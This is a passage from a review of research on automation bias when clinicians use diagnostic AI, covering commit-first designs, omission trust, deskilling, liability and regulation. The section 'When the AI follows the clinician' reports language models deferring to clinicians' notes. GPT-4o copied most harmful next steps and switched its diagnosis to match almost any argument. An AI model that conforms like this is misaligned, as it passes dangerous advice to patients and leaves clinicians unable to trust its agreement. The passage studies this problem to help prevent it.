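A follow-up to these studies combined training with the kind of help that Sakamoto and colleagues had planned. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, yellow or red light. This rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

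The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial cannot separate the effect of the case-by-case rating from that of the benchmark figure, but the rating probably mattered more, because the benchmark figure is the same for good and bad recommendations.

Planted errors may also be unusually easy for such a system to catch. The researchers inserted mistakes that ChatGPT had not made, so other models had a good chance of noticing them. When ChatGPT itself gets a difficult case wrong, the other models may make the same mistake and rate the answer highly. Physicians who had learned to rely on the light would then have less reason to check.

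### Diagnosing before seeing the AI's answer

In a commit-first design, the clinician records her own diagnosis before the software reveals the AI's, then keeps or changes her own. This order is meant to give her a judgment to compare with the AI's answer, because a clinician who sees that answer first may look mainly for evidence that supports it.

Early evidence came from people without medical training. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 online participants to make pictured meals healthier by replacing the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, after waiting 30 seconds, or if they clicked a button. As a group, these three "cognitive forcing" designs reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest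 ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

Professionals who committed to an answer first also followed the AI less. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. One group saw the AI's output with the X-ray, and the other saw it only after recording their own answers. The second group agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed an answer when the AI disagreed. They also found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it, even though disagreement is a good reason to ask for one.

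The order of reading had little effect on findings that could threaten the animal's life, and it did not affect the time taken. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but those who saw its output from the start also followed its errors, so they did only slightly better than those who committed to their own reading first.

### The AI as first or second opinion

Everett and colleagues compared both orders in their 2026 trial with a language model. Overall scores were only 3 points higher when physicians saw the AI's opinion first. This difference could be due to chance, as the trial was only large enough to detect one of about 10 points. Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps, which most affect a patient, were 8.9 points higher for physicians who saw the AI's opinion first, a statistically significant difference.

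The AI alone scored higher than physicians without it, so an order that made physicians follow the AI more would tend to raise their scores. Because the researchers did not deliberately add errors to the AI's advice, the trial provides little evidence about which order better protects physicians from bad advice.

Unlike the veterinary radiologists, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's opinion often changed their answers afterward. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. The AI's written synthesis critiqued each diagnosis, which may be more persuasive than the probabilities the radiologists saw.

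Physicians took an average of 688 seconds per case when they committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, compared with 631 when they saw the AI's first. That difference could be due to chance, but it grew to a statistically significant 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. Over 20 cases a day, the extra time would add up to about half an hour.

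Showing the AI's suggestions from the start can take time too. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family physicians talk to simulated patients in 260 difficult consultations. In some, an AI displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation, based on what was said. Consultations with the AI took 10.7% longer, but the physician's final list of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of them, compared with 62.3% of those without it.

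When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for physicians who could not see it. The gap could be due to chance. Since physicians often made the same error without seeing the suggestion, many errors that look like overreliance may be mistakes they would have made anyway. A commit-first design can tell the two apart because it records what the clinician thought before the AI answered.

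### When the AI follows the clinician

Committing to a diagnosis before consulting the AI can backfire if the clinician types it into the chat, because the AI may copy it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI tended to copy both the physician's diagnoses and plans for the patient. Its recommendations included all the physician's next steps in 52% of sampled cases when it answered after the physician, and 24% when it answered first.

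Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how this affects accuracy. They gave 61 published hospital cases to eight language models in 21 configurations, with and without notes from a simulated clinician. When the notes listed the correct diagnosis among several others, the models were 20.4 percentage points more likely to include it in their own lists, partly because they copied it. They were 5.4 points less likely to include it when the notes left it out. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

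Copying can also pass on dangerous advice. Some of the notes recommended harmful next steps, and over repeated runs GPT-4o copied 78% of the steps that experts thought could lead to a patient's death.

The researchers then had the simulated clinician argue with the models, defending the right diagnosis when a model had chosen a wrong one and a plausible wrong diagnosis when it had chosen the right one. The results correspond to clinicians' relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). As with clinicians, a sum of 100% means the model cannot distinguish good advice from bad.

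| Model | Switched to the right diagnosis | Kept the right diagnosis | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 3% | 103% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 86% | 54% | 141% |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | 26% | 94% | 120% |

GPT-4o changed its answer to agree with nearly every argument, so a clinician can learn almost nothing from its agreement. Extended reasoning made GPT-5 less likely to change its answer, but apparently no better at distinguishing good arguments from bad ones. That comparison is imperfect because the two versions were wrong on different cases.

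In three models that Lopez and colleagues tested, adding to the notes a statement that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning recovered the accuracy lost to misleading notes and preserved the benefit of good ones. For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's diagnosis before sharing one's own. A clinician can do this and still commit to her own diagnosis first, as long as she records it where the AI cannot see it.

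### Independence or anchoring

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, argue that clinicians should record their own judgment before seeing the AI's in every case. An AI can catch a clinician's errors only if it makes different ones, and that advantage disappears when either follows the other. They propose that hospitals compare the two sets of errors before adopting an AI. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the AI is wrong in 60, and both are wrong in 15. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases.

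They would send every disagreement to another clinician who has not seen either answer. In the example, this would add at least 140 readings, a heavy load for a busy department, but it could correct errors that neither the clinician nor the AI would catch alone.

The objection to having clinicians record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's is that they may then defend it, particularly if changing it feels like admitting a mistake. Many of the experiments described earlier had clinicians answer first, including the one in which dermatologists switched to the AI's right answer in only 10% of the cases where they had been wrong. That experiment had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it cannot show whether committing to an answer was the cause. Physicians who used CORA also answered first, but they switched in 64% of such cases, so recording an answer does not always keep clinicians from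 changing it.

If committing first makes clinicians reject good and bad advice equally often, its value depends on whether the clinician or the AI is usually right when they disagree. In the earlier example, the dermatologist is right 64% of the time and the AI 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 cases, only the AI is right in 288 and only she is right in 128. If committing first makes her keep her own answer in an extra 10% of each group, she avoids 13 errors but makes 29 new ones. If the percentages were reversed, so that she was more accurate than the AI, she would avoid 29 errors and make 13 new ones.

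The case for committing first is therefore strongest when clinicians have evidence the AI lacks, such as a physical examination, or when following a wrong suggestion would do much more harm than rejecting a correct one. It is weaker when the AI is clearly more accurate, unless committing first also helps clinicians tell good advice from bad. Neither Fogliato and colleagues nor Everett and colleagues found that it did.

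A hospital can save some of the time by asking clinicians to reconsider only when the AI disagrees with them. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, a randomized experiment, used this procedure. Participants recorded a diagnosis and their confidence, saw the AI's conclusion, and went straight to the next case if it matched their diagnosis. However, clinicians are not asked to reconsider when they and the AI make the same mistake.

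Alternatively, a hospital could require a first diagnosis in only a random sample of cases. Clinicians would see the AI's output immediately in the rest, and the sample would still provide the unassisted answers needed to calculate RAIR and RSR.

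## How misplaced trust harms patients over time

Most experiments on diagnostic AI last a few hours, but a hospital may use the same software for years. Over that time clinicians may check its output less, their own skills may fade, and the software may become less accurate. Each change can be too gradual to notice from case to case.

### A framework with feedback

Karraz and Shahin designed their framework, MDEF-AI, to cover such changes. Its main chain has five links:

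1. The system has certain characteristics, such as its accuracy, its alerts and its screen design.
2. These affect how clinicians interact with it, including their trust, their automation bias and their mental workload.
3. Clinicians respond by accepting or rejecting its output, after checking it more or less thoroughly.
4. Their response affects the quality of the decision.
5. The decision affects the patient's safety.

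Time pressure, training and the mix of patients can strengthen or weaken every link. Three feedback loops then run from the later links back to the earlier ones:

- Within a short time, good and bad outcomes change clinicians' trust. One memorable failure may lower it too far, even if the AI performs well overall.
- Over a longer period, a hospital can use its results to adjust alert thresholds, retrain the software or redesign the screen. Karraz and Shahin say most hospitals that use AI lack this loop.
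- Over years, clinicians who seldom reason independently may lose skill. They then depend more on the AI, which gives them even less practice.

A trial that lasts three months could therefore find well-calibrated trust and still miss a loss of skill that takes years.

Karraz and Shahin have not tested the framework and present every connection in it as a proposition. It also contains no quantities, so it can't predict whether a hospital's patients will end up better or worse off. For now, it is mainly useful as a list of what to measure.

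### When the AI finds nothing

The most distinctive part of the framework is omission trust, which means reading the absence of an AI alert as evidence that the patient is well, regardless of how often the AI misses the disease. Suppose 1,000 people with a lung nodule have a scan, and the AI has a sensitivity of 95%. It misses 50 of them. How many of those 50 leave without a diagnosis depends on how carefully the radiologist looks after a clean result:

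extra missed diagnoses = nodules the AI missed × (share she would find without AI − share she finds after a clean result)

Suppose an AI gives a clean result to 50 patients who have a disease. If a clinician would have found 70% of these cases without AI but finds only 40% after a clean result, she finds 20 instead of 35, and 15 more patients go undiagnosed. That number would be zero if she looked just as carefully as before and 35 if she stopped looking altogether.

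The AI can still be a large benefit overall, though not to the 15 patients harmed because the clinician trusted it when it flagged nothing. Suppose she would find 800 of the 1,000 nodules without it. If she accepts all 950 correct flags and finds 20 of the 50 nodules the AI missed, she finds 970.

A radiologist is right to find some reassurance in a clean result. In the X-ray example from the first section, only 5 of 815 clean results were wrong, so if her time is limited, she should spend more of it on the flagged images. Her trust becomes a problem when she doesn't account for the AI missing the disease more often in some groups of patients than in others. Suppose that of 1,000 people with a nodule, 900 belong to groups that were common in the AI's training data, for whom its sensitivity is 97%. The other 100 belong to a group for whom it is 77%. The AI misses 27 people in the larger group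 and 23 in the smaller one. Overall sensitivity is still 95%, but a tenth of the patients account for nearly half of the misses.

Scores that are too low for one group can also escape notice in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an audit of US software that selected patients for extra care. The software used past spending as a measure of illness. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill, it underestimated their needs. When researchers simulated a version based on illness itself, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

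### Is omission trust a new idea?

Human-factors researchers have long distinguished errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong instruction, from errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not report it. Omission trust seems very likely to be a cause of errors of omission.

Karraz and Shahin argue that their idea is new and compare it with five related ones, including automation bias. They define automation bias as accepting a recommendation that was given, which excludes errors of omission. Other researchers use the term more broadly. For example, an eye-tracking study of cancers that an AI failed to mark has "automation bias" in its title.

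Karraz and Shahin also argue that omission trust needs different remedies. They say a commit-first design cannot interrupt it because a clean result contains no recommendation to question. But in their example, the radiologist has to record her own assessment only for X-rays that the AI flags. A hospital could require one for every X-ray before the software reveals its result, which would cover clean results too but take considerably more time. Their argument is stronger for a sepsis monitor that runs in the background all day, because nurses don't receive its negative results at any particular moment.

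Karraz and Shahin add that the harm is invisible, because incident reports record a missed diagnosis after a clean AI result as a human error. But software can log a clean result as easily as a flag. They propose that incident reports state whether an AI was running, what it showed and whether anyone checked independently. Hospitals could therefore track this harm.

The concept adds a distinction between a belief and the error it may cause. A radiologist can miss a nodule after a clean AI result because she is tired or because the nodule is faint. To show that the clean result caused the miss, researchers have to compare how carefully clinicians search after such a result with how carefully they search without AI.

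### Cancers that the AI did not mark

Karraz and Shahin wrote in August 2026 that nobody had tested omission trust directly, but a study published in July comes close. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tracked the eyes of ten NHS breast screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms, and the AI missed a cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14 (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*).

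In this study, mentioned in the first section, readers looked less at the cancers the AI had missed, as omission trust would predict. The fall in their sensitivity means a typical reader found ten of the 14 cancers without the AI and five or six with it.

Another explanation is that the AI's marks elsewhere on the image drew readers' attention away. AuntMinnie reports that mammograms with four or more marks took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for those with none. The AI made far more errors than screening software normally does, so the drop may be a different size in a clinic.

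Two other mammography studies are harder to interpret. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists judged 758 examinations, half of which showed cancer. They found 307 of the 379 cancers without AI and 284 with it. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed. But they also correctly cleared 326 of the 379 examinations without cancer, up from 255. The AI was set to match how radiologists work in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, so it may have made them more reluctant to recall anyone.

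In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI read each mammogram first and a person read it second. The second readers missed 45 cancers, 32 of which the AI had also missed. Many of the 45 were small or subtle, and the AI and a person can each miss such cancers independently, so the overlap alone doesn't show that the lack of an AI flag misled anyone. In the other 13 cases, the reader dismissed a correct flag.

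Evidence from real screening is more reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes the Swedish trial of 105,934 women, in which screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Interval cancers were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), even though radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If radiologists did look less carefully at mammograms that the AI rated as low risk, the AI's benefits outweighed the harm.

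Older software did worse. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2015 study of 271 US radiologists and more than 300,000 patients, which found that computer-aided detection brought no benefit and lowered sensitivity. At the time, US radiologists used such software for more than 70% of screening mammograms.

### How a good record can raise the danger

Clinicians have good reason to check an AI less when it rarely fails. Checking less saves time while the AI stays reliable, but it puts patients at risk if the AI gets worse. The table continues the example of 1,000 people with a nodule, on the assumption that the radiologist accepts every correct flag.

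| Situation | AI misses | Radiologist finds | Nobody finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sensitivity, careful checking | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| 95% sensitivity, less checking | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 80% sensitivity, careful checking | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| 80% sensitivity, less checking | 200 | 80 | 120 |

Suppose the AI's good record leads the radiologist to check less, and a software update or a new scanner then lowers its sensitivity to 80%. The number of undiagnosed patients rises from 30 to 120. It would have been 60 if she had kept checking carefully.

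Less checking also makes a fall in the AI's sensitivity harder to notice. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year, about 40 of them from women with cancer. At 95% sensitivity, the AI misses two cancers, and if she checks less she finds about one of them. At 80%, it misses eight and she finds about three, while careful checking would have found five or six. Two extra finds in a year are easy to put down to chance, and she may never hear about the cancers she missed.

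The evidence covers only part of this sequence. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the sepsis model whose errors went unnoticed was in use at hundreds of US hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. In a later test on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. But the test did not show that the model had ever been good, or that clinicians had become less vigilant because they trusted it. The mammography experiment cannot show whether early accuracy makes clinicians less vigilant either, because every radiologist in it began with ten correct suggestions.

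Karraz and Shahin propose that language models create an additional feedback loop. A model that is usually right produces invented facts so rarely that clinicians get little practice spotting them and gradually become less skeptical. Invented facts read as fluently as true ones, so clinicians have to check each claim in an answer against another source. Karraz and Shahin suggest exercises with planted errors to maintain this habit.

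### Do clinicians lose skill?

A clinician can catch the AI's misses only if she can still find the disease on her own. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews the main evidence that this ability may decline, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centers. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before their centers introduced it and in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

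The confidence interval for this fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and a change in the patients is more plausible. Once a center has AI, doctors may use it more for some kinds of patient than others, so the patients they examine without it may differ from those they examined before. The association remained after statistical adjustment, but the adjustment could correct only for differences the researchers had recorded.

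The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall appeared in several centers and among most of the doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They also said it was larger in centers that started with higher detection rates. That pattern could arise by chance, because an unusually high rate in one period tends to be followed by a lower one.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

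| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. Afterwards their rate was still higher than at the start, but the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for which endoscopist had performed each examination. The three who had started with the lowest rates performed only 56 of the 476 later examinations, which raised the group's average. The experienced endoscopists' rate hardly changed, although, given the margin of error, it could have fallen to about 23%.

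Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. A loss of vigilance might therefore fade once the AI is gone. A simpler possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the AI enough for their unassisted work to suffer, since it did not help them find more polyps.

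Even if doctors do lose skill, patients might not be worse off as long as the AI is always available. In a randomized trial of 685 patients, also summarized in *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. That gain of about 14 points is larger than the 6 points the Polish doctors lost when they worked without AI. The danger is greatest when the software is unavailable or misses something.

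Some hospital leaders expect technology to make the lost skills unnecessary. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports that Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive, remembers the fear that surgeons trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Chehade says the technology improved over 15 to 20 years until many of those complications no longer required open surgery. The comparison holds for diagnosis only if AI becomes reliable enough that nobody needs to catch its errors.

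### AI as a trainer

A novice has no diagnostic skill to lose and may gain some by watching an AI. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, tested this with 576 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital who were new to reading CT scans. After a lecture and a workshop on ten cases, the trainees judged whether lung nodules on 30 scans were cancerous. Surgery or three years of follow-up had confirmed the correct answers. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

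In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 336 trainees to have AI during the workshop only, the test only, both or neither.

| When trainees had AI | Accuracy | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 79% |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 75% |
| Test only | 75.5% | 71% |
| Both | 81.3% | 83% |

Trainees who saw the AI's output only in the workshop later did better without it than those who had never seen it. Trainees who had AI only during the test were even more accurate because they raised fewer false alarms, but they missed more cancers than trainees without AI. AI can therefore improve a novice's overall accuracy while making missed cancers, the most dangerous kind of error, more common. Trainees who had AI in both the workshop and the test avoided this increase in missed cancers.

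In the second experiment, one group of trainees had AI for the first 15 scans but not for the last 15. On the last 15, they were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had AI, and they found more of the cancers. So using AI during real work does not necessarily prevent people from learning.

The study's conditions favored learning because the scan stayed visible beside the AI's output, trainees had to reach their own conclusion, and the best 3% won a cash prize. The researchers tested the trainees soon after they had used the AI, so the results don't show whether the skill lasts or how years of use affect an expert.

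Trainees who learn from the same AI may also come to make the same mistakes, which would make a second opinion less useful. He and colleagues combined the answers of three trainees by majority vote. Groups that had AI only in the workshop reached 73.3% accuracy, 6.4 points below the 79.7% expected if their errors had been independent. The shortfall for trainees without AI was slightly smaller, at 5.1 points.

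### When the law favors agreement

A clinician may follow an AI that she doesn't trust if disagreeing with it is legally risky. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes how researchers led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University studied this risk with mock juries. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered permanent damage. When the AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient. In another, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When the AI had flagged the cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient. In both cases, jurors sided with the patient more often than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

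A radiologist can come to rely on an AI more without trusting it more if her mistakes are worse for her when she has overruled a correct AI. Suppose a missed bleed is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up scan. She should then order the scan when the probability of a bleed is above about 5%. If missing a bleed is twice as bad for her when the AI flagged it, her threshold for flagged patients drops to about 2.4%. She will order a scan for a flagged patient with a 3% probability of a bleed, although she still believes that the flag is almost certainly false. A hospital that tracked overrides would see her following the AI more often and might conclude that she had come to trust it.

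The same incentive makes it more dangerous to trust the AI when it flags nothing. If a radiologist misses a cancer that the AI also missed, the AI's negative result helps her defend herself in a lawsuit. She therefore has less legal reason to look closely at scans the AI has cleared, even though she is the only safeguard for patients whose cancer it missed.

Jurors were less likely to rule against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. Bernstein's team also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's legal risk, if the doctor has time. These trials were simulated and measured jurors' reactions, not how radiologists practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the idea that AI will lead doctors to order more tests to protect themselves as plausible but untested.

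The same review cites a September 2026 article by Sokol, who reports that the body handling negligence claims for the NHS in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Sokol advises doctors to record a reason for accepting or rejecting an AI's recommendation, beyond the fact that the AI made it. In the United States, the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. According to Bettelheim, it also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose how well their products perform.

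### Promises a hospital can test

A hospital can hold the vendor to explicit promises instead of leaving each clinician to judge the software. The calibration checks that Kelly recommends are part of a set of three such promises.

| Promise | Evidence from the vendor | Possible response to a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is reliable | Accuracy and calibration for all patients | Recalibrate, retrain or suspend it |
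| It works for everyone it is meant for | The same figures by age, sex, ethnicity and type of disease | Recalibrate it, or exclude a group from its approved use |
| It signals when a case is unfamiliar | Uncertainty measures and how often it declines to answer | Retrain and retest it, or suspend it |

The vendor supplies the evidence, and the hospital's governance team and clinical safety officer verify it. Few of these measures have an accepted threshold, so each hospital has to decide how large a decline counts as a breach. Kelly calls the arrangement a contract but means a professional agreement, which doesn't settle who is legally liable.

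The vendor's promises would address the fall in the AI's sensitivity from 95% to 80%, provided that the hospital finds out which unflagged patients were ill. They would not protect patients when clinicians check less. In the earlier table, the vendor would have kept every promise because the AI's sensitivity stayed at 95%, but less checking still doubled the number of undiagnosed patients from 15 to 30.

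To detect that change, a hospital has to test its clinicians as well. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes regularly auditing how they perform without AI, but acknowledges that nobody knows how often to do so. Karraz and Shahin suggest simulations in which the AI finds nothing wrong with a patient who is ill. If the share of such cases that a department's radiologists catch fell from 70% to 40%, the department could detect the fall with about 40 test cases before it and 40 after, pooled across its radiologists. In routine screening, it would have to wait for far more cases.

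Karraz and Shahin also propose that, after a clean result, the software show how often it misses the disease in similar patients and whether the patient resembles those in its training data. In high-risk settings, it would also prompt for an independent check. They have not tested whether these changes would make clinicians look more carefully, and a prompt that appeared after every clean result would soon become easy to ignore.

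### What regulators require

The EU AI Act treats most AI in medical devices as high-risk. Vendors must declare how accurate their systems are, manage the risks and monitor performance after sale. The Act also requires human oversight, and explicitly requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias.

These duties do not yet apply to most diagnostic AI. As *Augmentation or erosion?* explains, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI that is a safety component of a product such as a medical device. For stand-alone high-risk systems, the new date is December 2, 2027. The Act's general transparency duties took effect on August 2, 2026, and the EU's medical device rules continue to apply in the meantime.

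The review warns that a hospital could meet a requirement for human oversight with a doctor who signs off on each output without examining it. It suggests studying override rates alongside clinical audits, because the rates alone are ambiguous.

The US Food and Drug Administration has guidance on planned changes to AI devices. According to Kelly, a "predetermined change control plan" should specify which changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test them and what results would be acceptable. The manufacturer should not release a change that fails. Extending the device to a new group of patients may require a new application.

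Such a plan could prevent an update that lowers an AI's sensitivity from 95% to 80%. It offers less protection when sensitivity stays at 95% but the new version misses different nodules from the old one. A radiologist who has learned to recheck faint nodules may then be rechecking the wrong ones, and the hospital would have to tell her what had changed.
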